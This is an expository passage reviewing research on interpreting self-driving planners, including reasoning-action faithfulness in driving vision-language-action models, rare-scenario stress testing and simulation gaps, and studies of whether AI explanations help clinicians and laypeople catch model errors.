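Counterfactual images give more direct evidence that the planner uses the camera. Gagvani and colleagues had one model propose edits to road scenes and another carry them out, producing 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. Changing a green light to red strongly changed a few features and, in the example they show, made the planned path stop instead of going forward. Adding a stop sign changed a different set of features and shortened the path. Some edits failed. In one, the editing model put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted several parked cars, so any change in the features could have come from the missing cars.

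The team also strengthened features one at a time, without changing the image, and recomputed the path. Strengthening feature 137 made the planner brake harder in all 64 scenes tested, which were the scenes where the feature was already most active. This feature belongs to the group that the team had labelled "fast straight driving", so an engineer who knew only the label might have expected the opposite effect.

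If a feature stands for "reason to stop", it should respond when a red light appears, and strengthening it should make the car brake. These two effects pointed in the same direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so one accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Individual features can be useful for influencing the planner, but an engineer would have to test each one before assuming it does what its name suggests.

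### Corrections made with the features

The planner often generates a good path and then picks a worse one. On average, its choice ranked 16.7th of the 50 paths it generated. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small correction module that reads the sparse features, estimates how far off each predicted error is, and adjusts it. The average rank improved to 15.6, and the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's fell by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from a base of 1.40 metres.

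Most of this gain did not depend on the sparse autoencoder. The same module reduced the error by 2.74% with the network's raw activity as input, and by 2.86% with a same-sized encoder trained from scratch for the task. The sparse features added roughly 0.6 percentage points, or less than a centimetre. The team also used validation data to decide when to stop training the module and reported results on the validation split, so the gain might be smaller on new scenes.

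Motzkus and Bernhard tried to remove harmful features instead of adding a module. They worked with GTRS, a model that gives each candidate path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and so on. This separation lets them ask which features influence which score. They begin with an estimate that is cheap to calculate for every feature at once:

influence ≈ (change in score per unit of the feature) × (feature's activity − its average activity)

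If a collision score falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in a feature, and the feature is at 3 in this scene but averages 1, its estimated influence is −0.4. The researchers check the largest estimates by setting each feature to its average, rerunning the scoring and measuring the actual change. They then discard the weak links.

The links exposed a probable shortcut. Features for a car ahead influenced the collision scores, as they should, but also the traffic light score. Cars often queue at red lights, so a stopped car ahead predicts a red light in the training data. The model seems to have learned to use the car as evidence of a red light, so it could misjudge the light when a car has stopped for another reason.

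The tracing also picked out feature 177, which had a bad influence on several scores, and two features closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and scored the chosen paths again. The scores below come from the benchmark's rules rather than the model's predictions.

| Score (1 is best) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
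| No collisions caused by the car | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Enough time before a possible collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The car stayed on the road more often and collided less, but it also covered less distance, so part of the improvement may come from more timid driving. The traffic light score was already almost perfect and barely changed.

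More than a quarter of the overall gain only made up for the drop in score caused by the autoencoder. Inserting it lowered the original model's score from 0.524 to 0.496, because it does not reproduce the model's activity exactly. A larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552 with no features suppressed. Small disturbances to this model can evidently help by accident, so the experiment needs a comparison with three randomly chosen features suppressed.

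It is also unclear whether the repair would work on new scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard tested it on the evaluation data of NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving, but they do not specify which scenes they used to choose the three features. If they chose and tested the features on the same scenes, the choice may partly reflect quirks of those scenes. Even separate scenes might not be independent, since NAVSIM contains several moments from the same drive and several drives through the same place. They also do not say what the three features represent, so the correction came from measuring the features' influence rather than from understanding what they represent.

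Tao and colleagues state that they searched for repairs and tested them on the same scenes. They started from two simulated collisions with trucks and looked for edits that would prevent them. Strengthening a pattern linked to cars avoided one collision, and removing a feature linked to roads avoided the other. Both edits also worked when the team changed the random numbers used to generate the path. But the edits were 2.5 and 10 times as large as the activity they altered. A change that large can push the network into a state it would never reach on the road, so it reveals little about what the feature does in ordinary driving.

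### Models that explain themselves in words

Some driving models write a sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk," before they produce a path. The best known are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, in which a network that processes images and language writes a short reason, and a second network generates the path from the first one's internal activity. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) deals with fitting the newest generation into a car's own computer, but the tests described here used earlier versions.

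The sentence a driving model writes to explain its action would again give people a point at which to check its reasoning if the planned path depended on that sentence. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some models derive the text and the path separately from the same visual features, so the text may only justify the action afterwards.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing the sentence but not the images. They deleted the sentence, negated its decision, or changed the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any change of wording can shift the model's path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The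 table gives the average shift in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA needed some text but responded much less to its content. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Deleting its sentence disturbed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while substituting a contrary sentence moved the path by about 0.6 metres on average and 2 metres at the end. The model can evidently plan without its stated reason, although a different reason can change the path. Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because even the largest of these shifts was only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a strict standard,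 and 2 metres could easily matter in traffic.

They also checked whether the car went in the direction stated in the sentence when the outputs were unedited. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both about chance level. AutoVLA did so in 66 of 74 scenes from the same set of recordings. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from the measure, which looked only at whether the path ended to the left or right of where the car started. On a road that bends to the right, a car can move slightly left within its lane and still end up further right. *Drive the Thoughts* identifies this as a general obstacle to checking such sentences while driving, because the words describe the scene and the path is a list of coordinates.

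AutoVLA's path hardly changed when the researchers changed the decision in the text, so its good result does not show that its explanations are faithful. The text and the path probably agree because both follow from the same inputs. An engineer could use the text to predict which way the car will go, but not to learn why it goes that way.

In a further test, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object the model had given as its reason. The new sentences never mentioned the missing object, but the path did not always match the new sentence. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same.

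In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) ignored the sentences and erased objects one at a time from 210 street scenes, measuring how far each removal moved Alpamayo 1's path. Removing a bus moved it by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48 and a car by 0.35. These averages are plausible, but the rankings within a scene were unstable. When the team repeated the test with different random numbers, only 40% of the three most influential objects remained in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The team had also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the model's input was unlike its training data throughout.

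Panda and colleagues then followed each removal through the network. In about 17% of cases, little changed at the point where the language network hands over to the path generator, but the path changed noticeably. They conclude that some influence bypasses the handover. A small difference could also pass through the handover and grow, since they found that the path generator amplifies small differences enormously.

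A model that answers questions about a scene well may not drive well either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9% right, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, though answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Its predicted paths were still among the most accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so it remains unclear how closely the two skills are related. Separately, the researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory text and its path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so the shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured over 349 recordings are better evidence.

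Developers might be able to train a closer connection between a model's stated reasoning and its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 scenes, with one reward for accurate paths and another for reasoning that an automatic judge rated as faithful. Because a planner can learn to score well with the judge without becoming more faithful, the researchers measured the result with a different model.

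### Rare scenes and moving cars

Gagvani and colleagues used a Waymo dataset selected for unusual situations, including roadworks, debris and emergency vehicles. They report driving quality separately for such categories but pool the sparse-feature results across all scenes. The planner had trained on scenes from the same collection, so the test scenes, though rare on the road, may not have been new to the model.

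Their grouping method also discards features that are active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, because there are too few cases to calculate reliable correlations. This removed 125 of the 384 features. A feature that responded only to overturned lorries would be discarded even if it were active in 500 validation scenes.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which scenes are new to Alpamayo. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the network behind Alpamayo 1 but not the 80,000 hours of driving used to train it. KE:SAI's model, which is much smaller and was trained on published data, did better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in a driving simulator.

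Nearly all the results in this section come from recorded driving, where the model's proposed path doesn't change what happens next in the recording. If a repair made a planner drift 10 centimetres to the left every half second, the error in a recording would stay at 10 centimetres each time, because each new image comes from wherever the human driver went. On the road, the next image would come from the car's new position. Unless the planner corrected itself, the car would be 2 metres off after ten seconds, and its camera would show a view of the road that no human driver had recorded. Gagvani and colleagues did not test their features or corrections with the planner controlling the car's position, and Tao and colleagues simulated a single four-second plan that the car could not revise.

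## How are driving systems tested on rare and dangerous situations?

Recorded drives contain few dangerous moments, so developers also test on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators that respond to the car's actions. Public roads are the most realistic, but serious crashes are so rare that a car has to drive an enormous distance before developers can estimate how often it causes them.

### Why road mileage is not enough

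Suppose that human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in 100 million miles, a rate r of 0.00000001 per mile. The chance of driving n miles without such a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, testers need a distance at which a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 300 million miles

For any rare event, the required test distance is about three times the average distance between events. If one crash happens during the test, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

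In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock compared self-driving cars with the death rate on US roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

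A large robotaxi service can cover these distances faster. If 3,000 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 300 million miles in less than two years. But passengers and other road users would bear the risk during the test, and the result would apply only to the software that did the driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software change can require new evidence. Engineers also can't tell from a low crash rate which situation will cause the next crash.

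### Known and unknown hazards

Some dangers arise even when nothing in the car has broken. A camera may work as designed and still miss a red light because the sun is low behind the signal. The international standard for such dangers is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It applies to systems from automatic emergency braking to fully driverless cars, while another standard covers broken parts and software faults.

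ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Suppose a car recognises traffic lights. Its developers know that it copes with rain, so rain is a known safe situation. They also know that it can miss a light against low sun, so low sun is a known hazardous one. They have not thought of a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights along a motorway. That situation is unknown and hazardous if the car would brake hard behind the lorry, and unknown and safe if it would ignore the lights.

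Testing is meant to shrink the group of unknown hazardous situations. Once a tester has found the lorry, it becomes a known hazard, and developers can change the software or restrict where and when the car operates. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of each group represents the number of situations in it, not their risk. One common hazard can injure more people than a thousand very rare ones. The standard requires developers to assess known hazards explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It offers 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. However, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it offers no way to measure how many hazardous situations there are or how often they occur.

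*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system must not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. With invented figures, if drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and cause 300,000 such collisions, they average one per 2 million kilometres. The system would then have to drive about 6 million kilometres without braking wrongly, or 12 million with a safety factor of two.

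The calculated test distance is feasible for a driver-assistance feature, but for a self-driving car it is longer than any developer could cover before release. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of reducing this distance and found gaps in all of them and no alternative that could fully replace road driving. They worked with Continental, a car parts supplier with an interest in shorter tests, which makes their negative conclusion more credible.

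### Searching for the most probable crash

Simulators let developers test dangerous situations safely and repeatedly, but most randomly simulated runs contain only uneventful driving. A directed search looks for crashes instead. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between searching for any failure, searching for the most probable failure, and estimating how probable failure is. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers these methods as well as mathematical proofs of safety and monitoring during use.

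Adaptive stress testing pursues the second goal, the most probable failure. Researchers first used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

1. Engineers define what counts as a failure, here any collision, and specify how pedestrians and sensor errors normally vary.
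2. The simulator places the car and the pedestrian at their starting positions.
3. At every time step, the search program chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car's software receives the distorted measurements and responds as it would on the road.
4. The program receives a small penalty for each choice, which grows with the choice's Mahalanobis distance from normal behaviour. If the run ends without a collision, it also receives a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian.
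5. A reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error, adjusts the choices to reduce the total penalty, and the process repeats from step 2.

The large penalty directs the search towards collisions, and the small penalties favour those that require the least unusual behaviour. The method doesn't require access to the internals of the car's software, so it also works on an end-to-end model or a competitor's product.

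Koren and colleagues tested a deliberately simple driving program that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. In one test, the car hit a pedestrian who kept walking normally, and the total penalty for unusual behavior was 1.7. In another, the pedestrian had to turn towards the car to be hit, and the penalty was 62. The researchers blamed the car for the first collision and the pedestrian for the second. That makes sense, because a car that hits someone behaving normally is probably at fault.

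A neural network found these collisions after about 800,000 simulator steps in each test. An older search method took 491 million steps to find the collision that required unusual behaviour, but 1.85 million to find the easy one. The neural network's advantage therefore depends heavily on how hard the collision is to find.

An invented example with just two variables shows why the most probable crash can be hard to guess. Let u be how much earlier than usual a pedestrian steps out, and v how far the sensors misplace the pedestrian away from the road. Both are in standard deviations, vary independently and follow a bell curve centred on zero. The car hits the pedestrian whenever u + v is at least 4. The probability density of any combination is proportional to

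e^(−(u² + v²)/2)

A crash in which a pedestrian steps out extremely early and the sensors work perfectly (u = 4, v = 0) has a relative probability of e^−8. A crash that combines a moderately early pedestrian with a moderate sensor error (u = 2, v = 2) has a relative probability of e^−4, which is 55 times as high. An engineer who varied one factor at a time would find only the very improbable crashes.

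### From crashes to a crash rate

In this example, the car hits the pedestrian in 0.23% of encounters, or about once in 430. A developer who doesn't know that figure could estimate it from 1,000 random runs. These would contain only about two crashes, so the estimate would typically be off by 65% of the true value.

Importance sampling gives a better estimate by making crashes common in the simulator and then correcting for having done so. Since the search has found a crash at u = 2 and v = 2, the developer draws both variables from bell curves centred on 2 instead of 0. About half the runs now end in a crash. Each crash counts only in proportion to how much more often it occurs in the simulator than it would in traffic:

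weight = p(u, v) / q(u, v) = e^(4 − 2(u + v))

Here p is the density in traffic and q the density in the simulator. Suppose that five of ten runs end in a crash.

| u + v in the crash | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.0150 | 0.0082 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

The weights add up to about 0.027. Dividing by all ten runs gives an estimate of 0.27%, close to the true 0.23%. Ten runs could easily have given a worse estimate, but with 1,000 the typical error falls to about 6%. If the car has one such encounter every 1,000 miles, a crash rate of 0.23% means 2.3 crashes per million miles.

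The estimate can be badly wrong if the search has missed another kind of crash. Suppose the car also hits pedestrians who step out at least 3 standard deviations later than usual, because by then it has started to accelerate. The true crash rate would then be 0.37%. But 1,000 runs centred on an early pedestrian would almost certainly include no late one, so the estimate would stay near 0.23% and its calculated error would be small.

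The estimate also depends on how pedestrians and sensors are assumed to behave. If both vary 20% more widely in traffic than the developer assumed, the original crash rate rises from 0.23% to 0.92%. Developers therefore still need road data to learn how often the conditions for a crash occur, even though simulation reduces the driving needed to observe crashes.

Another method, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare crash in stages. If one simulated run in ten brings the car within 5 metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those brings it within 2 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the crash probability is 1 in 1,000. Each stage takes only a modest number of runs to measure because its outcome is fairly common. Practitioners who took part in the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used similar techniques but struggled when a scenario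 had many variables.

### A test on commercial truck software

Until recently, researchers had tried these searches mostly on simple driving programs like Koren's, which crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of the searches to the planning software of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway. The search could change only where the truck perceived that vehicle to be. At a distance of 50 metres, the errors in perceived position along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres. The team chose this figure as an upper limit that a sensor should meet, and did not measure it on a real sensor.

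One study compared random errors with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on those, and repeats the process.

| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | no crashes |
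| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Random testing took 26 hours and completed 2,000 runs without a crash. By the formula used for road mileage, this shows with 95% confidence only that the truck crashes in fewer than about 1 in 670 such encounters. The directed searches each needed 1,000 simulated episodes of training first, but they took less time than the random test even with training included.

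Both searches chose errors that cause crashes, so the high percentages are not crash rates. Warner and colleagues did not use importance sampling to convert either set of crashes into a crash rate. The error sequences from the diffusion method were about as probable as ordinary random errors, while those from adaptive stress testing were vastly less probable, even though that method rewards probable sequences. A crash that costs two cents to find is therefore not necessarily more useful than one that costs 52 cents.

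A crash counted as unavoidable if preventing it would have required the truck to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which it could not do. Of the nine crashes from the diffusion method, four were unavoidable and five were planner failures. Ten other runs were near misses.

Such a search tests only the variables that engineers choose in advance, and a situation nobody has thought of may involve none of them. Here the search distorts the position of a vehicle that the truck has already detected, so it could never reveal that the truck fails to detect an overturned lorry.

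### Where explanation enters

A search for failures can return hundreds of crashes that share one cause. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes 52 reported scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) write that adaptive stress testing tends to return repetitive or unavoidable crashes. They added knowledge of driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures.

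Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the data varies most, and then clustered the results, which gave three groups. Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it, and the moments just before the crash mattered most. The team then rebuilt a typical sequence of errors for each group, and these sequences caused crashes in every scenario tested.

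This is good evidence that the patterns are enough to cause a crash, but not that they are the truck's main weaknesses, because the grouped crashes came from the method that finds improbable sequences. Part of the common pattern was also an artifact of the search program, which pushed the perceived vehicle to the right just before impact even though the crash did not require it. With an end-to-end driving model, engineers could also group crashes by which internal features were active.

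A group of crashes is more useful if people can read its description. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) searched for logical rules instead of individual crashes, such as a particular acceleration that takes a pedestrian into the road just as the car passes. At a simulated crossing, the rules it found produced a crash every time, about ten times as often as sampling with doubled standard deviations.

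**Finding the smallest change that prevents the crash** gives a counterfactual for a whole drive. In the two-variable example, take a crash with u = 2.5 and v = 2. If the pedestrian behaves the same way, the car stops in time once the sensor error falls just below 1.5, so modestly better sensors would have prevented the crash. The pedestrian would also have been safe after waiting slightly longer, but engineers cannot make that change. In the crossing test by Koren and colleagues, the useful change was to make the software look for pedestrians beyond the kerb.

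The smallest change that prevents a crash leaves a very near miss, so engineers also need a safety margin. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives each run a score that is positive if the car stayed safe, and higher the more the run would have to change to become unsafe. Repeating the test with small variations would show whether a repaired system avoids the crash by a wide margin or only narrowly.

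Engineers can use groups of similar crashes to choose which scenes to collect next. If the crashes in one group all involve a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, engineers can search their recordings for more half-hidden pedestrians. This saves a lot of work because most recordings show nothing new. Tech Brew reported that Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the 2026 CES trade show that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Motional built a system called Omnitag to find the helpful data in video, sound and laser measurements.

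### Mining and generating rare scenes

In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a more automated version of this process that uses two of its own tools, Meteor and Genario.

Meteor uses several AI agents to search millions of hours of recorded driving for recurring failures, then proposes a cause. In Mobileye's example, the driving system misses small, low objects on the road, and the proposed cause is that the system gives too little weight to objects that blend into the surface, are far away or have an unusual shape. Meteor writes search queries to find similar scenes and uses them to test the proposed cause. If these scenes confirm the weakness, Meteor selects scenes for retraining.

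Genario then generates artificial scenes that match the failure. It can place similar objects on other roads, change their shape and size, and add rain, snow, glare or darkness. These scenes supplement real recordings, since a company may have only a handful of any one rare event.

An engineer would want this sequence of failure, hypothesis, test and targeted data from an explanation, but Mobileye gives no figures for how many proposed causes were right or how much retraining reduced errors on new recordings. Meteor finds similar scenes with a model that links images to language, so it may miss a weakness that this model represents poorly. Combinations of conditions so rare that they will hardly ever recur are among the hardest cases to foresee, and Mobileye says that Meteor does not pursue them.

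Other developers also use AI-generated scenes for situations that are dangerous or hard to record, such as extreme weather or broken traffic lights. Some of these scenes come from generative world models, which learn from recordings how traffic looks and moves and can produce video of events that no camera recorded. In early 2026, NVIDIA announced simulation tools and driving data with its Alpamayo models. Developers can also use public collections of rare events, such as the Waymo dataset on which Gagvani and colleagues tested their planner.

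Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that developers cannot cover rare events by collecting examples of them, because new situations keep appearing, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He argues that cars need to reason about situations they have never met, as a newly qualified driver can. Even if he is right, developers would need to test that ability on unfamiliar scenes kept out of the training data.

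### Do simulated failures happen on the road?

A generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong about what a sensor would record. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real road hides real failures and creates false confidence. There are also false alarms, where the car fails only because of a flaw in the simulation, and engineers may spend weeks repairing a problem that does not exist.

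Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. Shadows, reflections and the timing of the car's hardware are hard to reproduce. Newer techniques rebuild a realistic scene from recordings, but they still have trouble with reflective surfaces and objects that change shape. The truck study avoided some of these problems by changing perceived positions directly instead of simulating images, but Warner and colleagues say they did not examine whether the crashes in the study would happen on the road.

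Fremont and colleagues compared simulated tests with tests of a real car. They scanned a California test track in detail and built a copy of it in a simulator. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. Software varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The team then repeated selected simulated cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

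Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 6.7% were unsafe. The simulator was therefore useful for deciding what to test on the track, because a run was about nine times as likely to be unsafe if its simulation had been unsafe. But three of the eight predicted dangers did not appear on the track, and a near miss occurred in a case that the simulator had classed as safe.

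With only eight runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, even if the runs were independent. The conditions also favoured agreement, since the team had copied the track closely, the roads were mostly flat with fresh markings, and the scenario involved one pedestrian at low speed. A simulator might be less accurate for a wet road at night, where sensors behave less predictably.

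False confidence is the harder error to discover, because developers have little reason to repeat a test that the car has passed in simulation. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small-scale car with its simulated copy and found that some failures of the driving network appeared only in the physical world. It recommends repeating passed tests with the real car, starting with those in which the network was least certain. This uses limited track time well, but it will miss failures where the network is confident, and networks are often confident when wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

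Research does not yet offer a general way to infer real failures from simulated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and road. About three quarters proposed a way to reduce it, most often by making scenes, road users or sensor images more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as how closely the images matched and whether the car also behaved the same way. A more realistic image may not change what the car does, and a small difference that nobody notices may decide whether it brakes. Developers therefore need to check whether the car passes and fails the same tests in simulation and on the road, for each kind of situation in which they rely on the simulator.

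## Do explanations help doctors and safety drivers notice errors?

Testing before release cannot find every weakness, so hospitals and self-driving car companies also rely on people to catch errors. Explanations are supposed to help doctors decide when to overrule a model's diagnosis and help safety drivers decide when to take the wheel. In a large experiment published in 2023, heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a faulty model's errors. In a self-driving car study published in 2026, a display of named concepts corrected a safety driver's beliefs about why the car was stopping.

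### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the survey ran in 13 states from April 2022 to January 2023, so it predates the models that hospitals can buy today.

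The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73%. For six more cases, they saw a model's estimates for the three diseases. Heatmaps over the X-rays were also shown to 226 of the clinicians, while the other 231 saw only the estimates. The team used a sound model and several it had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

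| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, no heatmap | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | 61.7% |

Heatmaps did not make up for the harm done by the biased models, even though the heatmaps were not misleading. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one from the model that relied on age. It highlights signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that bone density indicates a patient's age, and conclude that the model treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. Two thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically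 biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

The researchers deliberately made the bias severe, so the 11.3 points do not estimate the harm from an ordinary product. The small benefit of heatmaps with a sound model is more typical. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

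### How explanations raise trust in wrong answers

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Explanations can increase it by making both right and wrong answers more convincing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured this with 623 people who had no medical background. Each person judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole, once with a model's help and once without. The model classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help: the prediction and its confidence alone, or the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

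| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, so the type of help that was most useful when the model was right was also the most harmful when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. These effects cancel out if the model is right about 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 4.8 ≈ 0.42 × 6.5. The model was right 83% of the time in the experiment, so the written explanation was a net benefit.

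On unfamiliar cases, the model might be right only half the time. If people still reacted to it in the same way, they would be 3.9 points less accurate with the written explanation than without AI, and 3.0 points less accurate with the prediction alone. People might learn to distrust such a model, but only if they found out that its answers were wrong. The extra harm from written explanations is also less certain than the table suggests, because its margin of error only just excludes zero.

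The written explanations were unfaithful by design, because one network made the diagnosis and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, wrote reasons for it afterwards. The explanations rarely cited signs that were absent and more often cited ambiguous ones. For example, one supported a false melanoma diagnosis by pointing out that the two halves of a mole did not match.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, a study of 257 medical students who made 3,855 decisions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The students got advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 3.3. Another draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*,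 puts the two effects at 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would make the net gain only about 1.9. Explanations both helped and harmed in each draft, but the size of the net benefit evidently depends on the analysis.

The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before and after seeing the advice, which let Khanna and colleagues infer how accurate each student thought the AI was. When the advice came with explanations, the students treated correct advice as 88.2% likely to be right and incorrect advice as 79.2% likely to be right. They distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice, but overestimated the reliability of both.

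In an invented example, a student gives the right drug a 60% chance and the other four 10% each, and the AI recommends drug B, which is wrong. Suppose that the AI's errors fall evenly on the four wrong drugs. If a is the AI's accuracy, the student's belief in B should become

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)/4]

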